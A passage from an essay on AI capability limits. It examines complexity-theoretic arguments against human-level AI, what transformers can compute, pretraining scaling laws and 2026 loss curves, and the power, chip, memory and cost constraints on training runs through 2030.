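Zhao's levels fit the record of 2026 well, with the most striking results in mathematics and software. Systems based on statistical prediction have since proved major theorems, contrary to Zhao's claim that they "cannot prove mathematical theorems" because proof demands certainty. A model can propose a proof that may be wrong and a proof checker can then verify it, which is the combination Zhao describes at the top level.

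A low level also doesn't rule out progress on a task. Zhao puts Turing's halting problem at level 0, but in a 2025 competition, automated tools determined whether each of 2,057 test programs would stop, because the programs people write are much more regular than programs in general. Developers can also raise a task's level by adding an outside checker or by dividing the task into steps with their own feedback. Raising the level is hardest for level 1 tasks such as negotiation, where opponents adapt to what the learner has learnt, so Valiant's assumption of a fixed distribution fails.

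## Complexity theory: whether general intelligence is too hard to compute or learn

Learning theory deals with how many examples a learner needs, but even with plenty of them, a learner might still need an impossible amount of computation to find a rule that fits. Complexity theory studies how the computation a problem requires grows with the problem's size. Critics of AI have used it to make three claims: that some problems are too hard for any machine, that no machine can learn human-like intelligence from data in a reasonable time, and that the networks developers build today cannot carry out the computations that intelligence requires.

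### P, NP and the worst case

In complexity theory, a "problem" is a family of questions, such as whether a salesman can visit every town on a map and return home within a given distance. Each pair of a map and a distance is an instance of this problem. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm always solves in polynomial time, that is, within about nᶜ steps for an instance of n bits and a fixed c. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proof of any "yes" answer in polynomial time. For the salesman, a short enough route is such a proof, because a computer can quickly add up its distances.

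A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, so if P and NP are different, as nearly all complexity theorists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm solves it on every map. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A computer that performs 10¹⁵ steps per second would need about 40 million years to perform 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

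NP-hardness describes the worst case, so the cases people need to solve may be easier. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest, although the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits.

People disagree about how much such results can tell us about AI. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that hardness is a better basis than "intelligence" for thinking about what AI can do, because it has a technical definition. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of machines or people, arguing that its results mainly describe fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. This goes too far, because although real computers are finite, the theory is meant to study how fast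 the need for resources grows, as *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) explains. If a method's running time doubles with every extra town, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more towns in the same time.

### Superhuman chess without perfect chess

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that working out who wins from a given chess position on an n-by-n board takes exponential time in the worst case. Their proof does not assume that P and NP are different. The result doesn't apply to the ordinary board, which has a fixed size, but perfect play looks hopeless there too. Ordinary chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and a computer that examined 10¹⁵ of them per second would need about 10²² years to examine them all.

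Stockfish can't solve chess, but it beats every human player because it chooses better moves. Even the best human players are far from perfect play. Computers have worked out the best moves for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of them the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate.

To rule out superintelligence, an argument from computational hardness would have to show that people already do about as well as any efficient machine could. No theorem compares people with the best efficient algorithm. Computers already beat the best human players at chess, and they have solved a traveling salesman problem with 85,900 points, which is far more than anyone plans a route through by hand.

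### What the Unique Games proof adds

A machine that cannot always find the best answer might still get close, but for many problems, getting even slightly closer than current methods do is NP-hard. This follows from a conjecture that Subhash Khot made in 2002 and an OpenAI model proved in 2026.

A unique game has many variables, each of which takes one of k values. Each constraint links two variables, and for every value of one it allows exactly one value of the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. Khot's conjecture concerns games where a few constraints must fail. He proposed that for any ε > 0, if k is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from games in which no assignment satisfies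 more than a fraction ε. With ε = 0.01, the task is to distinguish games in which at least 99 per cent of the constraints can be satisfied together from games in which at most 1 per cent can.

OpenAI released the proof of the Unique Games conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a certificate for the proof checker Lean. *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that three computer scientists, amid rumours of the proof, rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the conjecture implies that a series of optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than semidefinite programming does.

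Max-Cut, for example, is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a method that first places the points on a high-dimensional sphere, with linked points as far apart as possible, which semidefinite programming can do in polynomial time. The method then cuts the sphere in half at random. If the best division has 1,000 crossing links, theirs has at least 878 on average. Theorists already knew that guaranteeing more than 941 was NP-hard, and the proof shows that guaranteeing 879 is too. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra had shown that the conjecture implies a similar limit for every problem that asks for an assignment satisfying as many constraints of a fixed type as possible.

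If P and NP are different, these limits will apply to a superintelligence too. However, 878 is a guarantee for every possible network, and an algorithm may find the best division of most networks that arise in practice. The limits also do not cover every problem. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results released with the proof, contains new algorithms as well as further hardness results, for example on colouring networks. One of the algorithms schedules jobs on three identical machines in polynomial time. Another solves Subset Sum, the problem of whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, in about 2^(0.49n) steps. The classic method takes about 2^(0.5n), so for 100 numbers the new algorithm needs roughly half as many steps.

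Hardness is a much firmer barrier where people create hard instances on purpose, as in cryptography. A good cipher must be hard to break for nearly every key, which is a stronger requirement than being hard in the worst case. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a present in which AI and other advances bring most of the benefits that P = NP would, while ciphers remain unbroken. A superintelligence might outperform people at nearly everything and still never break a well-designed cipher.

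### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and P versus NP

P versus NP was still open in December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture*. Even if the two classes differ, an NP-hard problem need not take exponential time, because many rates of growth lie between polynomial and exponential. Theorists who wanted a stronger conclusion usually assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition lists values for up to three variables and is met if at least one of them has its listed value. According to the hypothesis, there is some δ > 0 for which no algorithm can solve every instance of 3-SAT within 2^(δn) steps.

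This hypothesis is false, because for every δ > 0, however small, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(δn) steps. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reported the refutation by OpenAI's models in October, and Genewein and colleagues list another candidate refutation, by Anthropic's model Claude.

The refutation does not imply that P = NP, or that large instances are now easy. Running times of 2^√n and 2^(n/log₂ log₂ n) both eventually fall below 2^(δn) for every δ > 0, but with 1,000 variables the first is about 3 billion steps and the second about 10⁹¹.

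Arguments that some task needs exponential time lose their support if they relied on this hypothesis. So does a 2022 argument by Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues about attention, the operation language models use to relate the tokens of a text to one another. They argued that the time attention takes must grow with nearly the square of the text's length, but they assumed a stronger version of the hypothesis. Their conclusion could still be true for other reasons. The limits on approximation depend only on the assumption that P and NP differ, and the result about chess on large boards depends on neither assumption.

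If P equaled NP, and there were a practical algorithm for solving NP-complete problems, the prospects for superintelligence would improve. A machine could then quickly find the shortest fast program that fits a set of data, which would remove much of the difficulty of learning.

### Whether learning human behaviour is intractable

Learning can be NP-hard even for a tiny network. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest considered a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. They proved that determining whether any choice of weights classifies a given list of examples correctly is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts this result and concludes from it only that the existence of suitable weights is no general reason to expect training to find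 them. Developers can still train networks with billions of parameters because real data are not the worst case and a useful network does not have to fit every example.

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) makes the much stronger claim to have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions.

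1. Ingenia is looking for a program of at most K bits that produces a behaviour for any situation. A string of up to n bits describes each situation.
2. She can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution D of situations and human behaviours. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
3. She succeeds if, with a probability that isn't negligible, she finds a program A that does slightly better than chance:

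Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all behaviours, and Bₛ contains those a person might show in situation s. The term ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. This is a very low standard. If one behaviour in a hundred is appropriate, n = 1,000 and ε = 1/n, a program that behaves appropriately 1.1 per cent of the time would pass.

The theorem states that no polynomial-time method can do this. Van Rooij and colleagues prove it using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The problem supplies examples with yes-or-no labels and guarantees that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that determining which is true is NP-hard. If Ingenia had a fast method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. Success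 would show that a perfect program exists, and repeated failure would show that none does. Her method would then solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which is impossible if such problems are intractable.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that existing systems are "decoys", wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that engineers can't avoid the problem by building one mental capacity at a time, because putting the pieces together efficiently would mean solving the same intractable problem. NP-hardness is too weak to justify the word "astronomically", because it does not establish exponential growth, and the usual assumption for deriving exponential growth is now known to be false.

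### The objection about distributions

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a more serious flaw. The explanation of the theorem treats D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows D to be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The proof therefore shows that no fast method learns from *every* such distribution, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Theorists have known that general result, in substance, since Valiant's work in 1984.

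Human behaviour is highly structured. People mostly write grammatical sentences, and chess players make legal moves. Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "labels of photographs" would prove by the same steps that no machine can learn to recognise the images in ImageNet, a standard collection. Neural networks have recognised those images since 2012. The same steps would even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

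Van Rooij and colleagues' result isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, although they present it as one. They reason that Ingenia, their hypothetical engineer, works under better conditions than any real engineer. She does have better data, but her method has to work for every distribution, which is harder than finding one that only has to work for human behaviour.

A single distribution cannot be hard in the sense the theorem requires. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human behaviour comes from a computation, so some program produces it. A "learning method" that ignores the examples and prints that program would run very quickly and meet the standard. Nobody knows how to write this method, but it exists, and a problem is intractable only if no fast method exists. The theorem can be true only because it requires one method to work for many distributions.

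Existing systems also pass the low standard on some real human behaviour. If we treat a passage of text as the situation and the next token as the behaviour, the guarantees that Lotfi and colleagues calculated for LLaMA 2 easily meet it. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that rigorous tests show AI systems to be unlike people. They may be right, but a system can differ from people in many ways and still do far better than chance.

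Guerzhoy considers how someone might repair the proof. People can carry out almost any algorithm with pencil and paper, so human behaviour might include tasks that are provably hard to learn, such as encrypting messages. If the data include the intermediate steps, the task may become easy to learn. If they leave out both the steps and the secret key, the task is impossible, but this is uninteresting because no person could do it either. A repaired proof would also need an exact definition of human-like behaviour, and it would have to deal with learning methods whose built-in biases happen to suit that behaviour. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that human-level AI can't be learned.

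*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a wider set of arguments. It finds that even the arguments that can be stated formally are far from proven, usually because cognitive science is too undeveloped or because worst-case results do not cover the average case.

### Evolution and children

Intractability would apply to natural processes as well as to engineers. In an earlier proof, Kwisthout, Haselager and van Rooij considered "reactive" systems, which respond directly to what they sense. They showed that adapting such a system to a given task is NP-hard even in a rather simple world, and stated that this holds for engineering, development, evolution and learning, except under very special conditions. Evolution has still produced insects that find food and avoid predators. It did not have to solve the general problem, because it only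 had to keep what worked in the environments that existed.

The theorem about Ingenia doesn't formally cover evolution, which had no examples of human behaviour to copy. Children do have such examples, and they learn to speak and act much like the people around them. They could not do this if human behaviour were intractable to learn by any method. Evolution has prepared a child's brain for the task, so learning human behaviour is feasible for a learner with the right starting point. The remaining dispute is whether engineers can find a good enough starting point, which the theorem does not address.

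A superintelligence also doesn't have to behave like a person. AlphaZero learnt chess by playing against itself rather than by imitating human games. Even a repaired theorem would limit only systems that have to reproduce human behaviour.

### What a transformer can compute

Other critics object to the design of current neural networks. Bui (2025) argues in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that these networks cannot reach human-level AI at any scale, because they are "static function approximators" that cannot restructure themselves. Complexity theory provides a more exact version of this objection for the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models.

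A transformer processes a text's tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A model with 100 layers performs 100 rounds of calculation for each new token, whether the text before it has ten tokens or ten thousand. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that everything a transformer can compute in one pass through its layers lies in the complexity class TC⁰, if the number of bits in its internal numbers grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates, including gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1.

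Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and somebody gives a long list of swaps between cups. A person can find where the ball ends up by following it one swap at a time, but the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the list. Complexity theorists generally believe that circuits of fixed depth cannot solve this problem for lists of every length. If they are right, a transformer cannot solve it in one pass either, however many parameters it has.

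The limit is less severe in practice than it sounds. A network could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, which would take only about 20 rounds for a million swaps. A deep enough network could therefore handle any list of realistic length, although it would still not be deep enough for some longer list.

Language models can also avoid the limit by writing down intermediate steps. If a model records the ball's position after each swap, it can work out the next position from the last one in a single easy step. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in a second paper that a transformer that may write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve exactly the problems in P. To show that it can solve all of them, they had the transformer imitate a Turing machine. Each token records what the machine wrote and how it moved. To read the current square of the tape,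 the transformer looks back for the last token that recorded a change there. If the number of intermediate tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little power, but a number proportional to that length is enough to track the ball.

The objection about fixed depth therefore applies only to answers given without written reasoning, but the strongest models of 2026 reason at length before they answer. Like every efficient machine, they still cannot solve problems outside P in the worst case.

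Like the universal approximation theorem, these results concern what a network can compute with the right parameters, which training may never find. Suppose the label of a 50-bit input is 1 when an odd number of the bits in some secret subset are 1. A transformer can represent this rule in one pass. But a guess that gets all but one of the secret bits right agrees with the labels only half the time, the same as a random guess. A training method that improves the parameters in small steps therefore gets almost no indication of which changes help, and there are about 10¹⁵ subsets to try. A program that solves linear equations would find the subset from little more than 50 examples.

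Changing the examples can help as much as changing the method. Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that a network can learn such rules efficiently if its training examples include the intermediate results, in this case the running totals. Each total differs from the previous one by a single secret bit, so the network only has to find one bit among 50 at each step instead of guessing the whole subset at once.

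## Compute: what scaling buys and how long it can continue

Researchers have to measure how much a real network improves with more training computation, because no theorem predicts it. They train many networks of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the loss of each, and fit a formula called a scaling law to the results.

### The 2022 scaling law

The most influential scaling law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the losses of more than 400 models with

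L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network trained on unlimited text, because nobody can predict every word a person will write. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, and they shrink as the network grows and as it trains on more text, respectively. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. E was about 1.69 nats.

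DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives it a reducible loss of

406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.084 + 0.163 = 0.247.

A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as many tokens, takes a hundred times the computation to train. The two reducible terms of its loss are 0.038 and 0.086, for a total of 0.124. A hundredfold increase in computation therefore roughly halves the reducible loss. The total loss falls by only 6 per cent, from 1.94 to 1.81, because most of it is the irreducible term E.

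Toby Ord's much higher figure, that halving the error takes a million times the computation, matches an older formula. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the total loss fell roughly as computation to the power of −0.05, so halving it would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. Ord's figure differs from the one based on the 2022 formula mainly because that formula sets aside the part of the loss that no model could remove.

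Developers can also use the formula to decide how to divide computation between parameters and training text. If Chinchilla had been trained with ten times the parameters and a tenth of the text, it would have used the same computation, but its reducible loss would have been about 0.35 instead of 0.25. Most large models before 2022 similarly had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. The best ratio for a fixed training budget is about 20 tokens per parameter, though *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that developers often use far more tokens per parameter to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Adding parameters alone can't make up for a lack of text, because with Chinchilla's actual amount of text, the data term stays at 0.163 however large N becomes.

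The 2022 formula is now mostly of historical interest. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested whether the formula, fitted to small training runs, could predict the loss of larger ones. Its predictions were poor, and the error grew with the gap in computation between the small and large runs. Most researchers still expect that repeatedly multiplying computation by the same factor will bring ever smaller gains. Under the formula, if computation grows fourfold every year, the reducible loss falls by about 19 per cent a year. Starting from Chinchilla, it would fall by 0.047 in the first year, 0.038 in the second and 0.031 in the third.

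### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026 the loss of the leading models fell faster than before. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives the losses of the company's base models, which have finished pretraining but have had no reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured these losses on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki argues that most other methods in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

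The loss, in nats per token, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). It was 0.904 for GPT-4o, but by November 2026 it had fallen to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI has not released. GPT-4o therefore gave the correct next token a probability of about 40 per cent on average (the geometric mean), and GPT-6.2 Astra about 47 per cent. This small gain multiplies over a long passage, so GPT-6.2 Astra would give the correct next hundred tokens a probability about 1.6 million times higher than GPT-4o would.

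*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the step from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken six and a half years.

Anthropic replied in December by publishing its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, who led the work on the 2020 scaling law, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 all had 0.279. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and an unreleased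 model reached 0.225 in November.

The two companies' numbers can't be compared directly, but their rates of change can. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year up to February 2025 and by about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026. The decline sped up by a factor of a little over two, compared with seven at OpenAI. Anthropic's figure slightly exaggerates the change, because the last point is an internal model and the earlier ones are released models.

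These curves show that OpenAI's loss barely moved for two years and then fell, which rules out the explanation that pretraining had reached its limit. An article in Fortune (2025) expressed a popular belief when it argued in February that merely scaling computation and data no longer brought massive returns. Given the flat loss, this was a reasonable reading of OpenAI's products. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, thinks pretraining had simply become "boring" while reinforcement learning got the attention.

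### Rival explanations of the faster fall

If something like the 2022 formula holds, steady growth in computation can't make the loss fall faster and faster. An apparent acceleration would therefore mean that developers began to increase computation more quickly, that they improved their methods and data, or that the measurement is misleading.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years while research and hardware accumulated. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model of about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply all those ideas together and train larger models in quick succession. The largest training runs take three or four months by outside estimates, so the five or six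 months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left enough time. gw considers this the explanation that others have to beat.

Some of the data support gw's view. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. From GPT-4 to o3, a 2025 reasoning model, the loss fell by about 1 per cent. The loss of Anthropic's models fell by 11 per cent between March 2023 and February 2025, so Anthropic had less of a backlog to clear, and its curve later bent less sharply.

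Catching up doesn't obviously explain why Anthropic's curve bent. Another possibility is that AI systems had begun to speed up the research itself, which would affect both companies at about the same time. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts a similar explanation for gains in ability, in a comment added in late 2026 to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first change, so perhaps large-scale reinforcement learning caused both and reached Anthropic later. This is a good argument about the scores, but reinforcement learning can't explain the loss curves, because the companies measure loss before that training begins.

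Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact. The test set is small, as OpenAI admits, and it consists of code, on which newer models train more heavily. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the losses of 19 open models on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, and found that the three measures correlated strongly. This weakens the objection about code, though OpenAI may have shifted its training towards code more than the developers of those models did. Errors in OpenAI's test set also couldn't explain the bend in Anthropic's curve.

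The most useful missing data are the parameters, tokens and FLOP behind each point. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the points fell on one smooth curve, extra computation would explain the speed-up. If newer models had a much lower loss at equal computation, better methods or data would explain it. OpenAI could separate those two by training small models with the old and new recipes on the same text. Records of when researchers found each improvement would show whether a backlog existed. Later progress will also be evidence, since a company that is only catching up must slow down once it has used up its backlog.

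### Equal loss, unequal ability

A lower loss doesn't tell us how much more a model can do. 机器之心 reports scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, alongside the losses that OpenAI published:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

o3 scored 22 points above GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. It also beat GPT-4.5, which had a clearly lower one. The difference came after pretraining, when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's models followed a similar pattern. The three versions of Claude Sonnet with a loss of 0.279 scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.237 and the score rose by 9.5 points, about as much as it had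 risen across the three Sonnets with no fall in loss.

Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in open models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, their scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. A model could even have infinite loss and still be extremely capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite loss on any text containing that letter.

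Computation spent on reinforcement learning and on long answers has therefore become a second way to improve a model's abilities, though it may work better for some tasks than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures with the arrival of reasoning models. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, which gave models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Long reasoning also costs money each time somebody uses the model, whereas a developer pays for pretraining once.

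### The forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that would be feasible by the end of the decade. Training computation had been growing about fourfold a year, and GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times as much, would probably be possible. It worked out a separate ceiling for each of the main constraints:

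| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Supply of text and other data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Unavoidable delays during training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Two years later, single training runs look smaller than the trend implied. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, and fourfold annual growth from there gives about 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. But Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases much less. Some of these models set new records for ability. Kaplan's explanation, according to 机器之心, is that better algorithms have contributed more than larger runs. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding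 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, though it would still need enormous computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI forecast what would be feasible and said that developers might not pursue it, so small runs don't refute the forecast. But small runs do undermine an assumption people often drew from it, that each leap in ability would need a comparable increase in the size of the run.

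### Power and chips

Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, for a total of about 27 megawatts. The larger run would need 5,000 times the computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need 5,000/24, or about 200, times as much power as Llama 3.1, which is roughly 6 gigawatts.

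American data centres of all kinds used an average of about 20 gigawatts in 2024, and the whole country produced 477. Six gigawatts is therefore a small share of the national supply but a very large amount for one customer. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a later projection by Epoch AI that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site uses.

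Construction has kept pace so far. Epoch AI's summary page *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026, a ninefold increase. The first record-holder, xAI's Colossus, opened with about 100,000 H100s and so needed about 170 megawatts. If energy efficiency improved at its usual rate of 28 per cent a year, the largest site in mid-2026 drew about a gigawatt. On the same trend, the largest site would reach 6 gigawatts in 2028. New power stations take three to five years to build, so developers would have to start early, but they can also spread a training run over several sites.

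Chip production is growing more slowly than training runs used to grow. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has increased about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A developer whose runs grow fourfold a year has to make up the difference with longer runs or a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of global AI computation in 2025. Taking over the rest would cover the difference for about three years.

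Even so, the total may be enough for Epoch AI's forecast, which assumed that a single developer could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s for training. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. If its shipments also grew 2.5-fold a year, they would add up to about 180 million by the end of 2029, and Broadcom is only one supplier. Epoch AI expected the tightest constraints to be advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the supply of that memory.

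### Memory and the movement of data

High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and holds the model's parameters. Its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can finish, and the amount that fits into one machine limits how large a model developers can run quickly. A model with 7 trillion 8-bit parameters takes up 7 terabytes. *How to update if pre training is dead*, a forum discussion, notes that one of Nvidia's GB200 racks has 13.7 terabytes, enough for such a model and its working data. Servers of the previous generation had well under one terabyte each, and a rack planned for 2028 should have 147 terabytes. The limit on model size is therefore rising quickly, as long as factories can supply the memory.

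Training across many chips is also difficult because the updates must happen in sequence. The chips divide up a batch of text, calculate how the parameters should change, and exchange results before starting the next batch. A developer training on 100 trillion tokens in batches of 50 million would need 2 million updates in a row, and to finish within nine months, each could take at most 12 seconds. Adding chips shortens the arithmetic in each update but increases the communication. Larger batches reduce the number of updates, but beyond a certain size they waste computation because the additional text hardly improves each update.

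Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) estimated that delays in moving data would start to limit training runs beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and would stop them at about 2 × 10³¹. The first figure is a tenth of the training run size Epoch AI had forecast for 2030 a few months earlier. The paper suggested that much larger batches might avoid the delays. Nobody has tested this at full scale, and some developers have little reason to try while leading models are still below 10²⁶ FLOP.

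### What a training run costs

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, which 100,000 chips could supply in a month. At an assumed price of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost between $140 million and $210 million.

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of almost $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. A training run costing about $200 million would be about half of one per cent of the annual figure, so most of the money must go on experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

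At the same prices, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost $280 billion to $420 billion. Cheaper chips would reduce this, but Epoch AI also expected developers to need hundreds of billions of dollars. Its later projection put the leading supercomputer of 2030 at $200 billion. Developers could raise that much only if they earned revenue on that scale or investors expected them to. Training runs are therefore likely to stop growing for lack of money well before they reach physical limits.

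### Dettmers's case against further hardware gains

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks scaling will end much sooner. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) argues that people who predict superintelligence forget that computation takes place in physical machines. Steady progress in AI needs exponentially growing resources, which better hardware used to supply. In his view, the performance of AI chips for their price peaked in about 2018, and most improvements since have come from changes that engineers can make only once.

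Chips compute faster with shorter numbers. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and designers have since moved to 4 bits, but they can't keep halving the length for long. Moving data is a harder problem to solve. A processor has to fetch parameters from memory before it can use them, which takes longer the farther they have to travel, and faster arithmetic doesn't help a chip that is waiting for data. Dettmers expected only one or two more years of useful scaling.

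Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the company Together AI, replied within days. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that developers leave much of the performance of existing chips unused, and that designing software and hardware together could bring the next tenfold gain. He and Dettmers continued the debate in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Fu's point is correct but limited. A run that achieves 40 per cent of peak speed could become at most 2.5 times as fast by using the same arithmetic more efficiently. The rest of a tenfold gain would have to come from new chips or numbers stored in fewer bits, which are the one-off improvements Dettmers describes.

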